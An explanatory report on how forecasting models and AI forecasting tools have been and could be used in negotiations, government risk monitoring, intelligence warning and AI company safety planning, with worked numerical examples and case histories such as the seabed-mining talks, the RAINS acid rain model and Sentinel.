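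James Sebenius, who had worked with the American delegation, examined this case and three others in *The computer as mediator* (1982). He concluded that models can help negotiators learn, set an agenda and find deals that benefit both sides, as long as the models appear independent and credible. Models also help people save face, because a delegate can say that the analysis "convinced" him, which is easier than conceding to an opponent.

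Observers of such negotiations have since added that all parties must accept the use of a model, understand it to some degree and feel it is partly theirs, so negotiators should help build the model instead of just receiving its results. *Generic Computer Tools as Aids in Negotiation* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1990) later examined why people do or don't adopt these tools.

Negotiators still had to bargain over the biggest disputes. They could use the model to calculate how a fee would affect profits, but not to decide how much of the ocean's wealth belonged to poor countries or who should control the international body that would issue licences. Sebenius warns that models may be irrelevant where values clash. The Reagan administration refused to sign the finished treaty in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining. Kikugawa (2009) follows the dispute from that rejection to a new agreement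 in 1994, which dropped most of the detailed payment terms that the model had helped to settle.

Many delegates had expected the mines to appear in the 1980s or 1990s, but they did not, so the model helped people agree about an industry whose arrival they had badly misjudged. The account of the model's influence also comes mostly from people who took part or who teach negotiation, and there is no way to test whether the two sides would have compromised without it.

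### Acid rain across the Iron Curtain

A second model lasted much longer. Sulphur from power stations in some European countries was falling as acid rain on lakes and forests in others. In 1985 a group of governments promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%, a round number not based on where the pollution landed or what it cost to prevent. Britain and Poland, both large polluters, did not sign.

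The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, had meanwhile begun building a model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). Scientific bodies from both sides of the Cold War had founded the institute in 1972, so neither side could easily dismiss it as a tool of the other.

RAINS first estimates how much sulphur reaches each place. If country i emits E_i tonnes, a share t_ij of which falls on place j, and b_j arrives from other sources, then the total there is:

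D_j = b_j + Σ t_ij × E_i

The model then searches for the set of national cuts that brings every place below its target at the lowest total cost. A cut that costs more per tonne of emissions can be the better choice. Suppose preventing a tonne of sulphur emissions costs $600 in one country and $300 in another, but 30% of the first country's sulphur lands on a group of vulnerable lakes and only 10% of the second's does. Keeping a tonne out of the lakes then costs $2,000 in the first country and $3,000 in the second.

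Governments took part in almost every stage. They supplied figures on their own energy use and emissions, and their scientists mapped how much acid local soils and lakes could tolerate. The negotiators' technical group compared RAINS with two other models, from Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute. Past accuracy also mattered, because measurements from a network of stations across Europe could show whether the sulphur was landing where it was calculated to land.

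This changed the form of the agreement. In the Oslo Protocol of 1994, governments gave up the uniform cut and accepted different targets for different countries. They aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur that fell in 1990 and the amount nature could tolerate. For example, if 14 units fell where the land could tolerate 4, the target would be 8.

Governments, not the RAINS model, chose the 60% target after seeing what more and less ambitious targets would cost. They then bargained over their own share and timetable. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83% from their 1980 level by 2000, while Britain promised only 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010. Emissions fell steeply, but cheap natural gas and the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe would have lowered them even without a model.

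Both models were easier to inspect than an AI forecasting tool. A delegate could change one number in the MIT model and trace its effect on the result. If someone changes one assumption in a question to a language model, they will get a new probability and explanation, but the explanation may not give the real reason the probability changed, and a second run may give a different answer. Rivals could still copy the way governments worked with RAINS. They could write the questions together, agree on the sources, have each side submit objections, and compare several tools before anyone saw a final forecast.

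AI forecasting tools would also need the right kind of dispute. India and the United States disagreed over a calculation that neither had done properly, and the acid rain negotiators already wanted less acid rain. In both cases, the models predicted the effects of a possible agreement. Neither case required a government to accept a forecast that it would lose a war or that a project it valued was likely to fail.

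### The treaty forecast that Alexander set aside

Alexander received an unwelcome forecast of this kind in July 2026, when two tools put the chance of the US–China treaty he hoped for at 1% and 2.2%. The treaty would slow down AI and rely on checks on data centres. He set the forecasts aside because he thought the tools were not good at this sort of question. He added in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the tools the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his view of the world.

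His first reason justifies trusting the 1% forecast less, because the tools' reputation rests on questions that resolve within months and no similar treaty exists to supply a base rate. But a forecast outside the tested range could be wrong in either direction, so this reason alone doesn't suggest that the true chance is higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters did better than specialists at predicting how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Knowing how fast AI will improve also doesn't make someone an expert on which agreements China and the United States will sign.

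Alexander could use the experts' advantage and still keep the forecast. Suppose a tool gives a 10% chance of an AI advance that frightens both governments, a 10% chance of a treaty if that happens, and a 0.2% chance of a treaty if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for the treaty is then about 1.2%. Someone who accepts the tool's two treaty estimates but thinks the advance is 60% likely would get about 6%, which is five times as high but still unlikely. Anyone comparing the two forecasts can see that they differ only because of the estimate for the advance.

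There is some evidence that the tools misjudge diplomacy as well. In one example from FutureSearch, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3% chance on a question about talks between Israel and Lebanon. The model relied on an official declaration that the effort had collapsed, although military officers from the two countries were already meeting and only needed civilians to join them. The civilians joined on December 3. A model that relies on politicians' public statements will underestimate the chance of an agreement whenever the two sides posture before they settle, as they usually do. But FutureSearch picked this case because the model got it wrong, and many such forecasts would be needed to show that 3% is generally too low for talks between enemies.

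The clearest sign of a motivated rejection is that the person would have accepted a different answer. If the tools had given the treaty a 40% chance, its supporters would probably have quoted them. People can guard against this by deciding, before they ask a tool anything, which kinds of question they will trust it on, and then ignoring its answers to other kinds of question, even welcome ones. Someone who rejects a forecast should also be able to give a different number and point to the step where the tool went wrong. Alexander had a plausible reason for rejecting the forecast, but he found it after seeing the answer and offered no number of his own.

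He may not have needed to reject the forecast. It covered only a treaty with one particular method of enforcement, so the chance of some useful agreement could be considerably higher than 1%. Whether a campaign is worthwhile also depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If success would be valuable enough, raising the chance from 1% to 2% could justify a great deal of work, so a supporter could accept the tools' estimate and keep campaigning.

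People can also test the disagreement long before anyone signs a treaty. Someone who thinks the treaty is much more likely than the tools forecast should also think earlier steps are more likely, such as formal talks between American and Chinese officials on how to verify what data centres are doing. Suppose that person puts the chance of such talks by the end of 2027 at 30%, and the tools put it at 5%. Talks by then would be evidence of six to one for the person's view, while no talks would be evidence of about 1.4 to one for the tools' forecast.

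## Use by governments, companies and risk monitors

Governments and companies have begun to buy AI forecasts, but nobody appears to have published a case in which a forecast changed a decision about a technological risk. Aaron Rosenberg, an investor on Mantic's board, says in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) that traders have been the most eager customers. Traders soon learn whether a forecast was accurate, while a ministry preparing for a new weapon may wait ten years to find out.

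### What governments use

Mantic began advertising to business and political leaders in August 2025. According to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025), the company offered forecasts of geopolitical shocks, supply-chain disruptions and competitors' moves. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 Mantic had worked for the British government and was giving a large American company scenarios for how its industry might be regulated. Rosenberg told CNA that some government agencies had already integrated Mantic's AI. The company declined to name its customers, so outsiders can't tell what the agencies asked or whether anyone acted on the answers.

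The British government was paying for forecasts about AI before AI tools were good at forecasting. A £66,201 contract for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks" ran from January to March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024). People probably made most of those forecasts, since Metaculus's Pro Forecasters still clearly beat the best bots later that year.

The best-documented government system looks for new technologies but doesn't assign them probabilities. Analysts at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used to read up to 800 articles a month to find science that could matter to defence, and only about 1% were useful. The Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes the system that replaced this search. Software sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics,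 then picks out papers with few links to the others, since these may be the most novel. It filters them by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and language models assess the documents against Dstl's criteria. The system now sorts over 300,000 articles a month, and analysts find up to 40% of its selections useful.

The hit rate doesn't show how many useful articles the system misses. If 1% of the 300,000 articles were useful, analysts who still read 800 a month would find at most 320 of those 3,000. That would be forty times as many as before, but the most important article could easily be among the 2,680 they missed. Dstl could estimate the loss by having analysts read a random sample of the articles the software rejects.

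In the United States, the research organisation RAND ran a forecasting platform that used human forecasters. RAND wanted it to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but closed it in 2026. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, who made about 200,000 forecasts on 409 questions. The archive includes their scores and the outcomes, but not whether or how officials used the forecasts.

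RAND continues to advise on how to turn an official's problem into questions that forecasters can answer. In one of its examples, an official has to decide how to position NATO forces in Poland. The decision depends partly on whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, which in turn depends on how long Russia would need to rebuild its tank forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. An AI forecasting tool could estimate that time for a few dollars, but somebody has to work out that the decision depends on it.

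Another American project is still a pilot. In April 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) and its partners launched a website of forecasts about AI's effect on jobs, made by professional forecasters and members of the public on Metaculus. The first forecasts were that total employment would fall by 3.4% by 2035, whereas government projections were for 3.1% growth over the decade. The organisers plan to share the results with officials and colleges, which could use them to decide what to teach. The organisers have not yet reported anyone doing so.

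### Strategic warning in 2025 and now

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, examined how AI could help intelligence agencies foresee wars, coups and other shocks. They wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. After interviewing officials, academics and companies, they concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict such events or their consequences.

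They identified two obstacles to forecasting wars and coups. These events are rare, and most datasets held a few hundred cases at best, when developers would ideally have tens of thousands. Events can also depend on one person's decision. No model could have predicted that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire and trigger the Arab Spring.

Balakrishnan and colleagues saw most promise in tracking signs of rising risk, "the tinder and the kindling", and in quickly working out what might follow a shock. They recommended against trying to predict when a shock would occur. Even for the uses they favored, a forecast has to give analysts new information. A model that predicts Denmark will be more stable than Niger over the next two years may be well calibrated, but its forecast wouldn't help policymakers.

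The shortage of data now matters less for ordinary short-term questions, because language models can use news and history that nobody has put into a database. The best tools now match top human forecasters on such questions, but no contest has tested separately whether they can predict the outbreak of a war. Another obstacle remains, which is that some events depend on decisions that leaders haven't made yet.

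Classified information may improve forecasts less than agencies expect. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting, reports that people with access to it forecast no better than outsiders. That finding comes from tournament questions, many of which people could probably answer from public information, so it may not apply to a secret weapons programme.

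The 2025 report also proposed that agencies first collect consistent data, then have analysts compare forecasts from many different models, and eventually build one large simulation of how conflicts begin. The second step now looks the most practical, because agencies can already buy several tools. The simulation would cost far more, and a single wrong assumption could affect every forecast it made.

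However, buying several tools provides less variety than it seems to, because Mantic builds on models from the leading AI laboratories and its rivals do much the same. If five agencies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a danger and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five overlook it is about 1 in 3,000, but it rises to 20% if they all rely on the same model and repeat its mistakes. Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, told CNA that his tool had an advantage in the Metaculus Cup because it avoided the herd mentality of human entrants, but agencies that all bought the same tool would be acting as a herd too.

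Balakrishnan and colleagues suggested testing models on Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the Arab Spring, using only what analysts knew beforehand. But a language model's training data already includes the outcomes of all three, so it could produce the right answer without forecasting. Intelligence agencies could build a better test from their own archives, which contain dated reports on threats that never became public, including many that never materialized.

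### When a correct warning changes nothing

The attacks of September 11, 2001 show that a government can have good warnings and still not act on them. The national commission on the attacks traced what each agency had known. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and recommended checking them. On August 6 President Bush received a briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", which mentioned preparations for hijackings. Later that month agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who had been learning to fly a jumbo jet. The CIA also knew that two al-Qaeda members who later took part in the attacks had travelled to the United States.

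Nobody put these facts together. The managers at FBI headquarters responsible for bin Laden did not see the Phoenix memo until after the attacks. On the AI Policy Pod, the forecaster Peter Wildeford blamed poor coordination between agencies and a failure to ask how likely terrorists were to attack the country with hijacked aircraft. An AI tool with access to all four facts might have given a higher probability than any one agency did. But the agencies would have had to share their files with it, and the forecast would have had to reach someone who could order stronger cockpit doors.

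The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Agencies received a stream of threat reports that summer, many pointing to attacks abroad. At a panel reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Philip Tetlock warned that people often predict events poorly and then, with hindsight, become very confident in their explanations of them. Judging fairly whether officials should have acted on the Phoenix memo would require knowing how many equally alarming memos turned out to be wrong.

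Officials also have personal reasons to avoid numerical forecasts. Tetlock said that an eminent expert who makes one can at best tie with less eminent people, and more often loses status by being wrong. fp21 described an experiment in which forecasters with national security experience were more likely than those without it to ignore good advice from an algorithm, and were less accurate as a result.

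Some groups are trying to make forecasts easier to act on. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a pilot competition to write advice that a busy official could read in 15 minutes and act on within two days. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, supplied forecasts on five AI scenarios and a four-page template for policy advice. Wildeford's institute has proposed a council of experts that the US government could call together quickly when a new AI threat appears.

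Officials can also trust a forecast too much. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are not based on any validated method. They add that a government needs a justification it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom. An AI forecasting tool could make this problem worse because it will give a precise number for extinction risk as readily as for next month's petrol price, although only petrol price forecasts have a track record.

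A government still makes a judgement when it leaves out the number, because doing nothing assumes that the risk is low. It would help if every forecast came with the tool's record on similar questions. An official who saw "400 scored forecasts on elections, none on new weapons" would know that a forecast about new weapons had little support. At the Harvard panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, argued that a person should remain responsible for any major decision that follows from a forecast. That person still needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with the tool.

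### Forecasts inside AI companies

AI companies need forecasts because they have to finish their safeguards before they finish the model that requires them. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks were developing so that it could start on safety and security measures early enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for informal forecasts of how much further training might improve a model's results on dangerous tasks before the next full round of testing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 relied on a safety margin, with tests designed to raise an alert before a model reached a dangerous level. None of these versions required an AI forecasting tool, and the companies have since revised all three documents.

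Google DeepMind also hired outside human forecasters. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models on tasks such as hacking and persuasion, and professional forecasters from the Swift Centre estimated when AI would reach high scores on the tests. Shevlane, who co-wrote the paper, told CNA that he got the idea for Mantic at DeepMind, where he needed help predicting world events relevant to AI.

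Human forecasts of AI capabilities can be years late. In a study by Williams and colleagues, people forecast when AI would match expert virologists. A company that had timed its safeguards by those forecasts would have introduced them at least five years late.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to dividing the most serious risks into tiers, usually according to what a model can do. Each company must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts pooled with other companies. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, but can choose whether people or AI tools make the forecast.

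Suppose a company thinks its first model in the next tier is equally likely to arrive at any time between 6 and 18 months from now, and the security upgrade for that tier takes nine months. If the company starts the upgrade today, there is a 25% chance the model will be ready first. If it waits three months, the chance rises to 50%. The company can still hold the model back until the upgrade is finished, so the estimate partly depends on its own plans. A company under pressure to release might give a late date to postpone an expensive upgrade. The code doesn't set out a way to score past estimates, though scoring them would make this tactic easier to detect.

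Tests have had a more visible effect than forecasts. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, after testing the finished model, it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. With a good forecast, Anthropic could have known months earlier that it would need the safeguards, but there is no public evidence that it had one.

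### Sentinel

Sentinel is a small organisation that looks for early signs of global catastrophes and tries to respond to them. Its founder, Nuño Sempere, wrote a program that searches the news for keywords, uses a language model to judge the results, and emails human forecasters about anything urgent. The early version was overwhelming, according to Sentinel's history of the project. The system now goes through millions of news items a week. Language models filter them first, then Sentinel's forecasters assess the remaining events and add probabilities for a weekly newsletter.

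The most serious mistakes in such a system occur when the model filters out real warning signs before the forecasters see them. Suppose that two million items a week include ten real warning signs. If the model wrongly passes one harmless item in 10,000, the forecasters will receive about 200 false alarms, which they can read and discard. If it also misses a fifth of the real signs, they will never see two of the ten. Sentinel could miss fewer signs by setting the model to pass more items, but it would then need more forecasters to read them.

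Sentinel watches social media for AI incidents and new pathogens, and also follows Chinese military news (Sur and Sempere, *Sentinel*, 2025). The group had raised $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted. One option for the money in its plan was to increase spending on forecasters from about $85,000 to $264,000 a year.

The newsletter covers political shocks as well as technology. One summary on Sentinel's podcast opens with President Trump backing away from his plan for the United States to own Greenland. There seems to be no public count of how many of the group's alarms proved justified. Such a count would be hard to make, because an alarm about an outbreak with a 2% chance of becoming a pandemic may have been worth raising even if no pandemic follows.

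Sentinel's design addresses the problem that the September 11 warnings exposed. When the forecasters think a risk is high enough, they alert a separate emergency team and keep supplying it with forecasts. The team, which had nine members when Sempere described it, can telephone officials and publish advice, but it can't close an airport or order vaccines. Wintle et al. (2024) found that scanning for new threats helps policy most when organisations build it into their decision-making. An outside group has to persuade organisations to include it in that process, preferably before it has anything urgent to report.

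### Who should have the tools

Forethought thinks forecasting tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. Widely shared analysis makes it harder for powerful people to disguise self-serving actions. Governments and the public may also need the tools to keep up with AI progress.

Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast, according to the Hindustan Times. A superpower could always afford that, so cheap AI forecasting tools help small countries and charities more.

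Rich users can pay for more forecasts than others, and Forethought worries that this could give them an advantage if accuracy keeps rising with spending on computation. Simply running the same tool more often would not help them much, because its runs tend to share the same mistakes.

Better data and development could give rich users a larger and more lasting advantage. Mantic already gives its AI specialised data from behind paywalls, which other models can't easily reach. Forethought expects in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that AI will take over more of the work of building these tools, so whoever has the most computing power will be able to improve them fastest. Better forecasts could then bring in money for more computing power. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, told The Straits Times that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

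Forecasts can also help people who plan to do harm. Suppose an extremist is considering ten plans, nine with a 2% chance of success and one with a 20% chance, but can't tell which is which. Choosing at random gives a 3.8% chance of success. A tool that identified the best plan would make success about five times as likely. Companies can refuse such questions and report the people who ask them, but that won't stop someone who builds their own tool, and the bot that won the summer Metaculus Cup cost its maker only about $2,000.

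One argument for wide access to forecasting tools is that defenders can use them to find their own weak points first. This argument holds only if defenders can fix a weakness before an attacker exploits it. If a power company needs a year to protect a substation and an attacker needs a month to plan, giving both the same forecast on the same day helps the attacker. Companies that provide these tools could reduce this danger by letting defenders ask detailed questions about vulnerabilities before the public can.

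Wide use also creates a risk of dependence. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically. Officials who stopped making their own forecasts would be less likely to notice when a question was beyond a tool's abilities. Maintaining some forecasting skill need not take much training. In one study described by fp21, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and those with an hour of training were 41% more accurate.

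Forethought also fears that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and be hard to replace. It considers forecasting safer than most uses of AI in this respect because anyone can score the results. The exception is very long-range forecasting, which many of the important questions about new technology require. Forethought still favours adopting some tools early, since one product or another will get the advantage of being first. It suggests that public-interest groups with little money could test tools openly instead of building them.

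Bright Line Watch already publishes the forecasts of three commercial tools side by side. A similar group could ask the same three tools 100 questions about new technology every month and publish the answers before anyone knows the outcomes. At $8 per forecast, the price Alexander paid FutureSearch, this would cost $2,400 a month.
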